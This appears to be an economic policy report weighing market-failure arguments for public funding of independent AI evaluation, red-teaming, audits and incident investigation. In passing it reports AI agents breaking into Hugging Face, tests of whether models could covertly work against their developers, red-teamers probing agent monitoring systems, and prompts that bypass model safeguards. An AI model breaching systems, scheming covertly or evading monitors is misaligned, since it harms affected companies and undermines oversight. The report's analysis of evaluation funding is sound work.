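# Market failure tests for paying for third-party AI safety evaluation and red-teaming

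## What independent AI evaluation is and what a market failure test asks

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system by an organisation that did not build it and does not answer to the company that did. These evaluators give a model tasks and study its responses, try to get past its safeguards, and examine how its developer handles risk. Some are nonprofits, such as METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, and SecureBio, which specialises in biology. Others are companies, and a few are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

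Public interest in independent AI evaluation grew in the summer of 2026, after autonomous agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. That September, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. The promise leaves open who should pay. Taxpayers have little reason to pay for sound evaluations that companies would buy themselves, but the state may have a case for paying if companies won't buy evaluations or if the ones they buy are poor. A market failure test checks that case before any public money is spent. It requires someone to name the failure, show that it exists, and show that the money would correct it at an acceptable cost.

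### First, second and third parties

International standards classify testers by their interest in the thing being tested. A first party is whoever provides it, such as a factory whose own laboratory checks samples against the specification (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong). A second party has "a user interest in the object" (Electropedia, *second-party conformity assessment activity*, 2013), such as a buyer who sends an inspector to the factory. A third party is independent of both the provider and the users (Electropedia, *third-party conformity assessment activity*, 2013).

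In AI, Microsoft's internal red team does first-party evaluation. Victoria Westerhoff described the team at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). A hospital that tries out a chatbot before signing the contract does second-party evaluation. SecureBio did third-party evaluation when it tested OpenAI's Astra model for biological capabilities.

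AI researchers don't all draw the lines there. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) puts the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers in the second-party group, and reserves "third party" for the users, journalists and researchers who find flaws from outside. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines the term much more loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that could include another employee of the same company. This report follows the standards and counts an evaluator under contract to a developer as a third party so long as the developer doesn't control it. Whether the developer's money biases the evaluator's judgement is a separate question that a definition shouldn't settle in advance.

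### Five services

"Evaluation" covers quite different jobs. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck separates generating facts, such as running a test on a model, from analyzing evidence, such as reviewing a developer's argument that its model is safe. He finds it odd that well-known papers combine the two, since they require different skills and a security tester gains little from sharing an employer with whoever writes the overall verdict. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) combine them deliberately in *Frontier AI Auditing*, one of the papers he has in mind, arguing that even a rigorous test of one component can mislead about the risk from the company as a whole. That is a good reason to combine them when the goal is a verdict on a company. But Buck's separation is more useful for working out who would pay, and it needs to go further, because each job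 has different inputs and customers.

Before anyone can run a test, someone has to build it. That takes specialists in the hazard (virologists, say, or hackers), people who understand measurement, some computing power, and access to a few models to try the test on. Openly downloadable models are often enough. The product is a set of questions, a simulated environment, a scoring scheme or a piece of software. Westerhoff's team, for example, developed PyRIT, an open-source tool for red-teaming. The hard part is measuring the right thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models), gives the example of a test on pathogens, where a high score might mean that a model could help to make a weapon, or only that it knows microbiology. Other evaluators, developers and academics can reuse a good method many times,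 but its scores become much less informative once the questions leak into a model's training data.

Evaluators apply such methods to a particular frontier model, often in the weeks before its release. Access matters most in this kind of testing, and Brundage and colleagues sort it by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can only enter inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box access also shows some of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before it answers. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Evaluators may also want related material, such as versions of the model with fewer safeguards. An ordinary release version refuses dangerous questions, and the evaluator can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026, most evaluators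 had only black-box access.

Testing a model produces findings about what it can do, or what it tends to do when left to itself. The developer uses these findings first. It may add safeguards if the model performs strongly in hacking or biology, or delay the release if the model behaves badly. Governments and customers read the published part, usually a summary in the "system card" released with the model. The model may be capable of worse than the evaluator found.

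Red-teaming a business's AI product resembles evaluating a model, but it is different work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) distinguishes an AI model, which exists independently of any deployment, from an AI system, which is a model placed in an application. Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on somebody else's model. The assistant has the bank's instructions, a connection to customer accounts and perhaps the power to move money, and the red-teamer attacks the whole system. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, lists misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning among the usual techniques. The red-teamer needs the bank's permission, access to the working product and an attacker's imagination, but seldom needs much computing power.

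The nearest established business is penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own computer systems. Brundage and colleagues describe how testers combine small weaknesses into a realistic attack, then write a report that ranks the weaknesses by severity and recommends repairs. The bank's engineers use the equivalent report on the assistant, and its insurer might ask to see it. Most of the benefit goes to the buyer and its customers. Brundage and colleagues exclude businesses that only deploy other companies' models from their scheme, so their findings about frontier evaluation don't apply to this service.

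An audit checks a company's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. Auditors need policies, logs and board minutes more than computing power, and they need to talk to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." Auditors also need a meaningful standard, because confirming that a company thought about safety before a release tells no one anything useful. The auditor produces a reasoned opinion, ideally with a statement of how much confidence it deserves (Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose). The opinion is for people who can't see the records themselves, such as directors, investors, insurers and regulators. An early example is METR's review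 of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

An incident investigation starts after an incident, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. The evidence is mostly in the company's logs and its engineers' memories, so an investigator needs access to the company and enough time there. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days on site at OpenAI, and two further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) There was so much material that the three gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. An investigation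 produces an account of causes that OpenAI, the victim, regulators, courts and any other developer running similar agents can use.

A single contract can mix these jobs. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for outside evaluators working inside developers to examine all of the following: AI systems, significant incidents and company practices. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four assessors cover quite different work under one name. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will test whether models could work covertly against their developers, which is model testing. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations, which is closer to an audit. Goodfire's work on models in training is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The argument for public funding is unlikely to be the same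 for all of them.

### What economists mean by a failure

A market failure occurs when voluntary buying and selling provides less of a service, or a worse version of it, than its total benefits justify. For example, suppose a block of twenty flats has a broken light on the stairs. A new fitting costs £100 and is worth £10 to each household, or £200 in total. No single household will spend £100 to gain £10, so the stairs may stay dark. A high price isn't a market failure under this definition, and neither is a service that somebody would simply like more of.

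Markets can fail in several ways. A public good is one that many people can use at once without using it up, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A flood siren, for example, warns households that refused to pay for it as well as those that paid. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a wood stove fills the neighbour's garden with smoke, neither the stove's owner nor the firewood merchant pays for the harm. A spillover is an external benefit, often in the form of information. When a café succeeds on an untried street, rival chains learn for free that people there buy coffee. A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs, the driver never finds out whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

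Each of these plausibly applies to AI evaluation. Longpre and colleagues point to "universal" flaws that affect many general-purpose models at once, so a test that one developer pays for may also reveal flaws in its competitors' models. A clean report can come from a safe model or from a weak test, and the buyer may be unable to tell which. Most of the people whom a misused model would hurt are not parties to the contract between evaluator and developer.

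But a spillover doesn't amount to a market failure by itself, and a little arithmetic shows why. Call the cost of a test *c*, the buyer's own gain *b* and everyone else's gain *s*. The buyer goes ahead if *b* is at least *c*. The test is worth doing if *b* + *s* is at least *c*. The market fails only in the gap between the two conditions:

*b* < *c* ≤ *b* + *s*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a test costs £100,000 and brings outsiders £80,000 of benefit. If the developer gains £60,000, it won't buy the test, even though the total benefit is £140,000. A £40,000 subsidy would cover the developer's shortfall. If the developer gains £120,000, it will buy the test without a subsidy. The benefit to outsiders is still £80,000, but a grant would only replace money the developer would have spent anyway, which economists call crowding out.

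The same reasoning applies to each additional day of testing, so the market can still fail when developers buy some testing. A developer may well pay for one week and stop there, even though a second week would have been worth more to the public than it cost.

### Three situations that look alike

People who want public money for evaluation tend to say that "the market" isn't delivering. That can describe at least three states of affairs.

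There may be no market. Incident investigation seems close to this. METR, which supplied two of the three people who went into OpenAI, says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free or subsidised use of their products, so its work there is hard to describe as a sale. But the absence of a market is only weak evidence of a market failure. The benefits may be spread too widely for any one buyer to pay for the service, in which case public money is a natural remedy. The service may also not be worth its cost, and public money would then be wasted. Or the company may refuse to give outsiders access, a problem that funding doesn't solve.

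The market may instead be small but growing. The UK government's report *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) found demand and supply in the country's AI assurance market below their potential, but expected the market to keep growing, possibly past £6.53 billion by 2035. It attributed the shortfall to buyers' poor understanding of the risks and of the value of assurance, and to sellers' limited access to information about new models. "AI assurance" is a wide category, so the forecast is weak evidence about the market for testing frontier models, and it comes from a government that wants the sector to grow. Still, *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the accountants' body ICAEW, confirms that UK firms already sell assurance services. New industries usually start small, and grants to one that is already finding customers raise the problem of crowding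 out private spending. The obstacles in the UK report call for cheaper remedies than grants. DSIT, the government department responsible, planned an online platform to explain assurance to buyers and a toolkit for small firms.

The market may also be active but supply the wrong thing. NPR found in SecureBio's own disclosure that the nonprofit had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, gives 20 business days or more as the time an independent evaluation often needs. That figure isn't neutral, because evaluators have an interest in longer engagements, but SecureBio did have to cut the scope of its work. Funding more evaluators would produce more four-day tests but do little about the shortage of access, which the developer controls. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that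 the companies "have all the bargaining power" and proposed a legal mandate as the remedy. Public money could help here if it changed who chooses the evaluator and on what terms, which is a different proposal from expanding supply.

### The order of the questions

For each of the five services, the first question is whether a market exists and, if so, who sells, who buys, and at what price. The second is what specifically fails in that market, since "not enough testing" describes every situation above. If something does fail, the third question is whether a cheaper remedy would work. For instance, several speakers at the Stanford workshop asked for legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith, which would cost a government far less than hiring those researchers. Only then does it make sense to ask whether public money would lead to evaluation that would not have happened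 without it.

The order of the questions matters because any of the first three answers can end the inquiry. If banks already buy competent red-teaming for their AI assistants, and nobody can identify a market failure, a grant has nothing to correct. If an investigation's findings would protect a dozen companies but none of them will pay for it, the inquiry continues to the last question.

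## Who sells evaluations, who buys them and what they cost

The signs of a working market for evaluations include prices, repeat purchases, new sellers, and buyers other than the company being tested. Someone who pays for an evaluation wants it more than the money, and someone who buys again still does after seeing the result. People who risk their savings or careers to start selling evaluations expect to find customers. If an insurer pays to test another company's model, the demand doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

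Any one of these signs can mislead. A developer may repeatedly accept free help, which looks like repeat business unless someone checks the invoices. Investors can back a service that customers turn out not to want.

### The sellers

Most of the evaluators that AI companies now turn to are nonprofits, according to CNBC (2026). METR, the best known, gives most of its work away. It lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute among its funders. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR refuses company money and also donations from employees of frontier developers. The only earned income it mentions is a small contract with a government body, the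 European AI Office, to advise on measuring the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

Transluce and SecureBio are also nonprofits, but nonprofits can charge fees, so we can't tell who pays them from that status alone. Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs AI Evaluator Forum. NPR calls it an industry group, which sellers seldom form until several of them have interests to protect.

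Two other nonprofits do work that is less closely tied to model releases. Epoch AI builds difficult tests, such as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and relies mainly on donors, according to its *Funders* list. Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which argues for audits of frontier developers and designs frameworks for them. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. These donations are not purchases of audits, although some donors may eventually want to buy one.

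Vals AI, a company started in 2024, tests how well models do professional work in law, finance and software development, and also covers cybersecurity and biosecurity. Model developers pay for the tests. In the business magazine Inc. Russia, co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to a student paying the College Board to sit the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Vals keeps its questions secret so that developers can't train a model on the answers. Its customers also use the results to choose between models, and it has started a separate programme for US federal agencies.

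LMArena collects judgements from millions of ordinary users on how well models answer them. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses that want to know how models perform in fields such as medicine and engineering. LMArena (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Its evaluations measure how useful models are, which has little to do with whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

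Evaluation is a sideline for some firms. Scale AI mainly supplies training data to developers, but in February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose it as the first outside company to test models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The tests covered mathematics, reasoning and coding.

Accenture, a consultancy with about 799,000 staff, agreed in January 2026 to acquire Faculty, a British AI company of about 400 people, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Faculty had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and with the UK AI Security Institute on safety assessments, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal*. It also built AI systems for clients and sold software for business decisions. The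 companies did not disclose the terms, and any price would have covered the whole firm, so the acquisition is poor evidence of what red-teaming is worth. It does show that Accenture thought safety testing was worth owning as part of a wider AI business.

### What the headline sums count

Press reports on evaluators tend to put large sums of money side by side, although the money comes from different people for different reasons.

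| Organisation | Amount and date | What the money is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million, 2024 | Contributions for the year | CNBC |
| METR | About $71 million over six months, announced August 2026 | Commitments from donors | CNBC |
| AVERI | $7.5 million raised around its launch, towards a target of $13 million | Donations | The Decoder |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million, October 2026 | One donor's grant for general support | Epoch AI |
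| Vals AI | $40 million, August 2026 | Investment in the company | CNBC |
| LMArena | $150 million, January 2026 | Investment in the company | LMArena |
| LMArena | More than $30 million a year, December 2025 | Customers' use of its service, annualised | LMArena |

Only the last row measures customers buying evaluations. The figure is the company's own. It is an annualised rate, which projects sales from a short period over a whole year, so it implies sales of about $2.5 million a month at the end of 2025. Vals AI's revenue has grown eightfold since 2025, according to Inc. Russia, but we don't have a starting figure, so it could still be small.

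METR's two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 2024 sum comes from its tax filing and covers one year, while donors may pay out commitments over several years. But a fivefold difference is too large for that to explain, and METR's staff has grown much more slowly than its funding. It had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and CNBC reported fewer than 50 full-time employees in October 2026. Before the latest fundraising, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that METR was short of talent rather than money. It has advertised jobs with salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

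Salaries like that are unsurprising when many employers want the same few people. High pay is how a market draws people into a job, but the shortage matters for public spending because a grant to one evaluator may just help it hire from another. The shortage is worse in some kinds of evaluation than in others. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, and its tests of professional work may draw on a wider pool of people than METR's research on uncontrolled agents.

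### What an evaluation costs

Published prices for testing a frontier model are hard to find, but the evaluator's time gives a rough idea of the cost. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. At METR's highest advertised salary, three weeks of work costs about $29,000. In October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a second person from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Two people working for three weeks at the same rate would cost about $58,000. Both reports are in METR's *Updates*.

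The true cost is certainly higher, because the salary leaves out preparation, management, computing and the years it took to learn the work. But even if the full cost of the Anthropic exercise was five times the salary, it would be only about $145,000, which a company the size of Anthropic could easily afford. A bigger project, such as the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, would cost far more. For a short engagement, though, the evaluator's fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The developer also has to give up its engineers' time, open its systems to outsiders and accept that the findings may be embarrassing. Subsidizing the fee would not remove these other obstacles.

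### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

The largest sum attached to independent evaluation comes from an agreement that Anthropic and Accenture announced on 18 September 2026. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in an essay to embed outside evaluators in the company. Faculty will lead the work of evaluating and red-teaming Anthropic's models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims people intended.

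The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and releases it, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that this access lets them report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. One contract therefore covers model testing and something close to an audit, and may also cover some incident investigation. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

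Under the non-exclusive agreement, Accenture may do the same work for other developers, and Anthropic planned to name more evaluators within weeks. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits about trying out parts of the arrangement with the nonprofits' own money, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. In its announcement, Anthropic says it is doing so because the work is important and urgent, but that long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources". It had already proposed this in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic has an obvious financial interest in sharing the cost with taxpayers or rivals. But it is unusual for a buyer to say, when announcing a purchase, that someone else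 should be paying, and Anthropic did not have to say so.

Accenture and Anthropic already do a good deal of business together. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Whether an evaluator in that position can stay impartial is a question about who chooses and pays it. The relationship also makes the market harder to measure, because Accenture may value the contract partly for its other business with Anthropic, in which case its fee would not reflect the price of evaluation alone.

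Each company "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity in independent evaluation, while Accenture describes it as investment "in AI safety", which could include much more. Spread evenly, $1 billion comes to $200 million a year from each company. That is small for Accenture, which took in $18.72 billion in a single quarter, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). But $200 million is very large for the field. It would pay about 400 people for a year at METR's highest advertised salary, which is roughly Faculty's entire staff when Accenture agreed to buy it.

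It would be a mistake to add the two sums and call the result a $2 billion market. Investment in capacity is spending that makes later work possible, such as hiring, training and software, whereas revenue is what customers pay for work. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic pays Accenture $60 million in a year for evaluations and spends another $140 million on its own staff and computing to support them. Accenture adds $140 million of its own to the $60 million and spends it all on recruits and tools. Each company can truthfully report an investment of $200 million, but the combined $400 million counts the $60 million twice, and that $60 million payment is the only sale.

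Neither announcement gives the real equivalent of that $60 million. Both companies also used the word "expects", so the $1 billion is a plan that may change. The agreement is still good evidence that a frontier developer will pay an outsider for this work, but much weaker evidence of how much it will pay.

### What the UK government counted

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, a widely cited 2024 UK government report, estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added. Gross value added is the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it, so it is lower than sales.

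The definition covers consulting, training and advice on procedures as well as technical tools for assessing AI systems. Of the 524 firms, 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other products or services, and 33 are businesses that adopted assurance in-house. Only the remaining 84 specialise in assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the value added. A year later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledged that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. The count leaves out nonprofits such as METR because they don't provide commercial services.

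The figures are better evidence about ordinary businesses that use AI. Specialist firms' main customers were in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies are used to paying for outside checks. The number of specialist firms had risen to 84, from the 17 that a government study found in 2023. Differences in counting may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

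The government nearly tripled its 2035 market forecast by making a more optimistic assumption about AI adoption, without a new count of firms or customers. The 2024 report forecast £6.53 billion, assuming growth at a similar rate to the previous five years, or about 18% a year. The 2025 roadmap forecast over £18.8 billion if the barriers to widespread AI adoption come down, which requires growth of about 30% a year. Both forecasts start from the same £1.01 billion. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, published by the trade association techUK in June 2026, still used the 2024 estimate.

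The 2024 report also estimated that buyers could be spending between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than they were, a range too wide to plan with. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did the economic analysis, named four barriers in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*: unequal information, benefits to outsiders, uncertainty about the AI market, and failure to coordinate. It derived them from the market's characteristics and from economic theory. That makes them good candidates for a market failure test, but somebody still has to show that each one reduces what buyers purchase, and by how much.

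In a government-commissioned survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, only 35% were familiar with red-teaming as a way to check AI, while 94% were familiar with performance testing. Many companies have never heard of red-teaming, so they can't be refusing to pay for it.

### The signs in each service

Red-teaming and other checks on business products show the clearest signs of a market. Specialist firms have paying customers in several industries, and the number of firms has grown. Their customers aren't frontier developers, so the business doesn't depend on a handful of companies. However, the UK figures combine red-teaming with advice and training, and the survey suggests that red-teaming is one of the less familiar of these services. Someone who wanted to subsidise it would need to explain why the firms' own marketing won't make it better known.

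Some organizations that build AI tests sell them, while others rely mainly on donations. Vals AI and LMArena have found customers for tests of how well a model does useful work. Developers have a commercial reason to buy these tests, because the results help them improve their models and win customers. Epoch AI, which publishes research for anyone to use, relies mainly on donations, as does METR. METR's Hawk software for running large-scale evaluations is free, and its users include at least one government unit, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Vals also tests for cybersecurity and biosecurity, so the split isn't simply between usefulness and safety. Keeping a test private may matter as much as its subject, since Vals can charge partly because its test is available only through Vals.

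Repeat use of frontier model testing is easy to find, but payment for it is harder to find. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both before release, and took no fee from either company. Accenture's contract is a real purchase, and some of Faculty's earlier work for developers presumably was too. New sellers have also entered the market, but outside buyers are mostly missing. A business choosing a model may read the test results, but under Vals AI's arrangement the developer pays for the test. Governments are the main exception, and they buy through programmes they created themselves.

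An evaluator of frontier models has so few potential buyers that losing two customers may mean losing most of its income. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC with the question "Is my business going to dry up?" A red-teamer with thousands of potential buyers is less exposed, because if one bank dislikes its report, it can sell to other banks.

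Ordinary companies can already buy audits of their AI, and the UK government considers auditing relatively mature compared with other kinds of assurance. There is less evidence of a market for audits of frontier developers. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic evidently finds the reviews worth having, but METR doesn't take money from companies, so we can't infer from them what Anthropic would pay. Brundage expects other customers to appear. When AVERI launched, he told reporters that large businesses might demand an audit before they build critical operations on a model, and that insurers, who he said move fast, might demand one before they write a policy. Both ideas are plausible, and new laws may also increase demand, but these forecasts don't show that a market exists yet.

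There is almost no sign of a market for incident investigation. OpenAI wanted METR's help after the Hugging Face breach but didn't pay for it. Incidents are irregular, so a firm would struggle to support itself by investigating them. Embedded evaluators may change this a little. If Accenture's staff are working inside Anthropic when something goes wrong, they will do part of the investigation under a contract Anthropic has already paid for.

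### Do donations show that there is no market?

Evaluators may depend on charity because nobody will buy what they offer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) come close to this view in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, where they call the funding of independent assessors "brittle and unsustainable". They worry about small organisations becoming dependent on the companies they assess. Donors can also lose interest, and evaluators who need new donations every few years can't easily promise to be available for the next model.

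But METR's reliance on donations isn't evidence that developers are unwilling to pay, because METR doesn't accept payment from them. It regards independent funding as part of what makes its research accurate. Anthropic has agreed to pay Accenture for similar work, so it would probably pay METR too if METR charged. The donations may even hide demand, since philanthropy, like public money, can crowd out private spending. A developer has less reason to hire an evaluator if it can get a respected one by providing only access and computing.

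The rush of new sellers supports the opposite reading, since firms don't usually enter a market or expand this quickly when there is nothing to sell. Vals AI more than tripled its staff within a year, LMArena went from no commercial product to a $30 million annual rate in under four months, and one of the world's largest consultancies has entered the market. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that he expects an "influx of capital".

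The fastest growth for which there are figures is in testing how useful models are, which developers want to know whether or not anyone worries about safety. LMArena's sales therefore don't prove that a market will supply tests for biological weapons. The agreement with Accenture is more relevant, but it came after a summer of incidents and less than a week after a public promise by Anthropic's chief executive. In those circumstances, a company may buy evaluation for the sake of its reputation and stop when news coverage fades.

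On balance, the entry of new firms is good evidence of a working market in business assurance and commercial benchmarks. A case for public money there would have to start by explaining what the existing sellers can't do. The evidence is only suggestive for frontier safety testing and barely relevant to investigations. If Anthropic renews Accenture's contract in a quiet year, or an insurer pays for a test of somebody else's model, that will be stronger evidence about the market than the size of any announcement.

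## How the benefits of a test spread beyond its buyer

A market for evaluations can still supply too few of them, because each buyer pays only for what a test is worth to its own business. If Anthropic pays someone to invent a better test of hacking ability and OpenAI then uses it too, Anthropic won't have considered OpenAI's gain when deciding how much to spend. Around 1960, economists worked out the consequences of this problem for scientific research. Most of their reasoning applies to AI testing, with the large exception that a published test can become less useful over time.

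### Why markets underproduce information

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) starts from the low cost of passing on information. Any number of engineers can use the same test result without using it up. The owner also struggles to charge for it, since the first customer can copy it at little or no cost. Legal protection helps only in part, because people tend to reveal information by using it and take it with them when they change jobs. Arrow gives the example of tests showing that a metal resists heat. A manufacturer who uses the metal benefits from the tests, as does a researcher who hears about them and tries related metals, but no workable patent system would let the owner charge everyone who benefits.

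Arrow concluded that private firms will spend too little on research, and that the shortfall is worse because research is risky and they can't fully insure against failure. He also found that when an owner manages to charge for information, some people who would have benefited go without it, even though sharing it with them would have cost almost nothing. A grant to build more tests would not help people use good tests that already exist but that their owners keep to themselves.

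Arrow argued that underinvestment is worst in basic research, because its main use is in further research, where it is hardest to charge for. In 1959, Richard Nelson had used market failure to argue for public support of basic research. Looking back on that paper in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still thought that basic findings should be open to everyone, since a field advances faster when many people with competing ideas can work on it. The essay's abstract adds that a finding often makes many inventions possible, but nobody can predict which. However, Nelson had become dissatisfied with explaining public research purely as a response to market failure. Showing that firms do a job badly doesn't show who would do it well, so even if developers spend too little on test methods, a government agency wouldn't necessarily be good at inventing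 them.

### Who gains from what an evaluation produces

The benefits of a test method spread furthest, so developing methods is the part of evaluation that most resembles basic research. Suppose a group of virologists spends a year developing a better way to test models for dangerous help with pathogens. Once they describe it in a journal, every developer could apply it to every new model, government evaluators could apply it to models whose developers paid nothing, and academics could improve it. Few of these people would have any reason to pay the virologists.

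A test result for a single model is useful to fewer people than a new testing method. It mainly helps the developer, its customers, and rivals who want to gauge the competition, and it loses much of its value when the next model comes out. The developer probably captures a larger share of the benefit than it would from a new method, although people whom an accident might have hurt also benefit if the developer acts on the result.

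A red-teamer may find a prompt that makes one company's model ignore its safeguards and also works on four other companies' models. The company that paid for the test can fix its own model, but the other four can fix theirs only if they hear about the finding, preferably before an attacker does. Publishing it immediately might therefore do harm, whereas privately warning the affected companies would deliver most of the benefit.

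How far benefits spread also depends on the service. A red-teamer's report on a bank's AI assistant is little use to anyone else, because much of it concerns how that bank connected the assistant to its accounts, but other developers can learn from an incident investigation. An audit opinion is mainly for outsiders, but it can also help the audited company get cheaper insurance or sell more easily, which gives the company a reason to pay for it.

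### When developers can pay together

The earlier condition for a market failure involved one buyer and everyone else. With several possible buyers there is another possibility, which is that they share the cost. Call the cost *c*, the gain to each developer *v*, the number of developers *n* and the gain to outsiders *s*. Then:

- One developer will buy the method alone if *v* ≥ *c*.
- The developers can afford it together if *n* × *v* ≥ *c*.
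- It is worth having if *n* × *v* + *s* ≥ *c*.

Take an invented method that costs $6 million and brings outsiders $8 million of benefit. There are five developers.

| | Each developer gains $2 million | Each developer gains $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers' combined gain | $10 million | $5 million |
| Outsiders' gain | $8 million | $8 million |
| Total benefit | $18 million | $13 million |
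| Cost | $6 million | $6 million |
| Would one developer buy it alone? | No | No |
| Could the five afford it together? | Yes | No |

If each developer gains $2 million from the method, the five can split its $6 million cost equally and each come out $800,000 ahead. If each gains only $1 million, the same split leaves all of them worse off, so they won't buy the method even though its total benefit, including the benefit to others, is more than twice its cost. A public contribution of $1 million would cover the shortfall. A grant for the full $6 million would also work, but up to $5 million of it would replace money that the developers could have paid.

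Outsiders gain $8 million in both cases, but taxpayers are needed in only one. Whether the public should pay therefore depends on the size of the spillover, and also on how much the developers gain together and whether they can organise themselves to pay.

Developers may find it difficult to organise joint funding even when each would gain more than its share of the cost. If four developers pay $1.5 million each, the fifth gets the method for nothing and gains the full $2 million, so each would prefer to let the others pay. One solution is for each to promise its share only if the others do the same. Another is to share the method only with those who pay, which makes it a club good, meaning that many can use it at once but the members can keep others out. Five companies should find it much easier to organise than thousands of banks would, and frontier developers already have an industry body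 in the Frontier Model Forum. Arrow thought that research institutes financed by industries could play a bigger part. Developers may still disagree about what to test, since each would prefer a method that makes its own models look good.

If the five developers in the club keep the method to themselves, academics and government evaluators can't use it, and some of the $8 million in benefits is lost. The best use of public money might then be to pay the club to share the method with them, which could cost much less than inventing it.

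The developers may also buy too modest a version of the method. Suppose spending another $3 million to improve it would bring the five developers a combined $2 million in extra benefits and outsiders $4 million. The developers would turn down the improvement, although it is worth $6 million in total.

### How sellers keep the benefits to themselves

Appropriability is the share of a service's total benefit that its buyer or seller can capture. Sellers of evaluations can raise it by keeping the test questions secret, as Vals AI does, or by licensing testing software for a fee and forbidding customers to pass it on. A confidentiality clause can also raise it by barring the evaluator from telling anyone else about a weakness, which gives the developer that paid for the work a head start on its rivals. All of these make it more likely that somebody will pay for the test.

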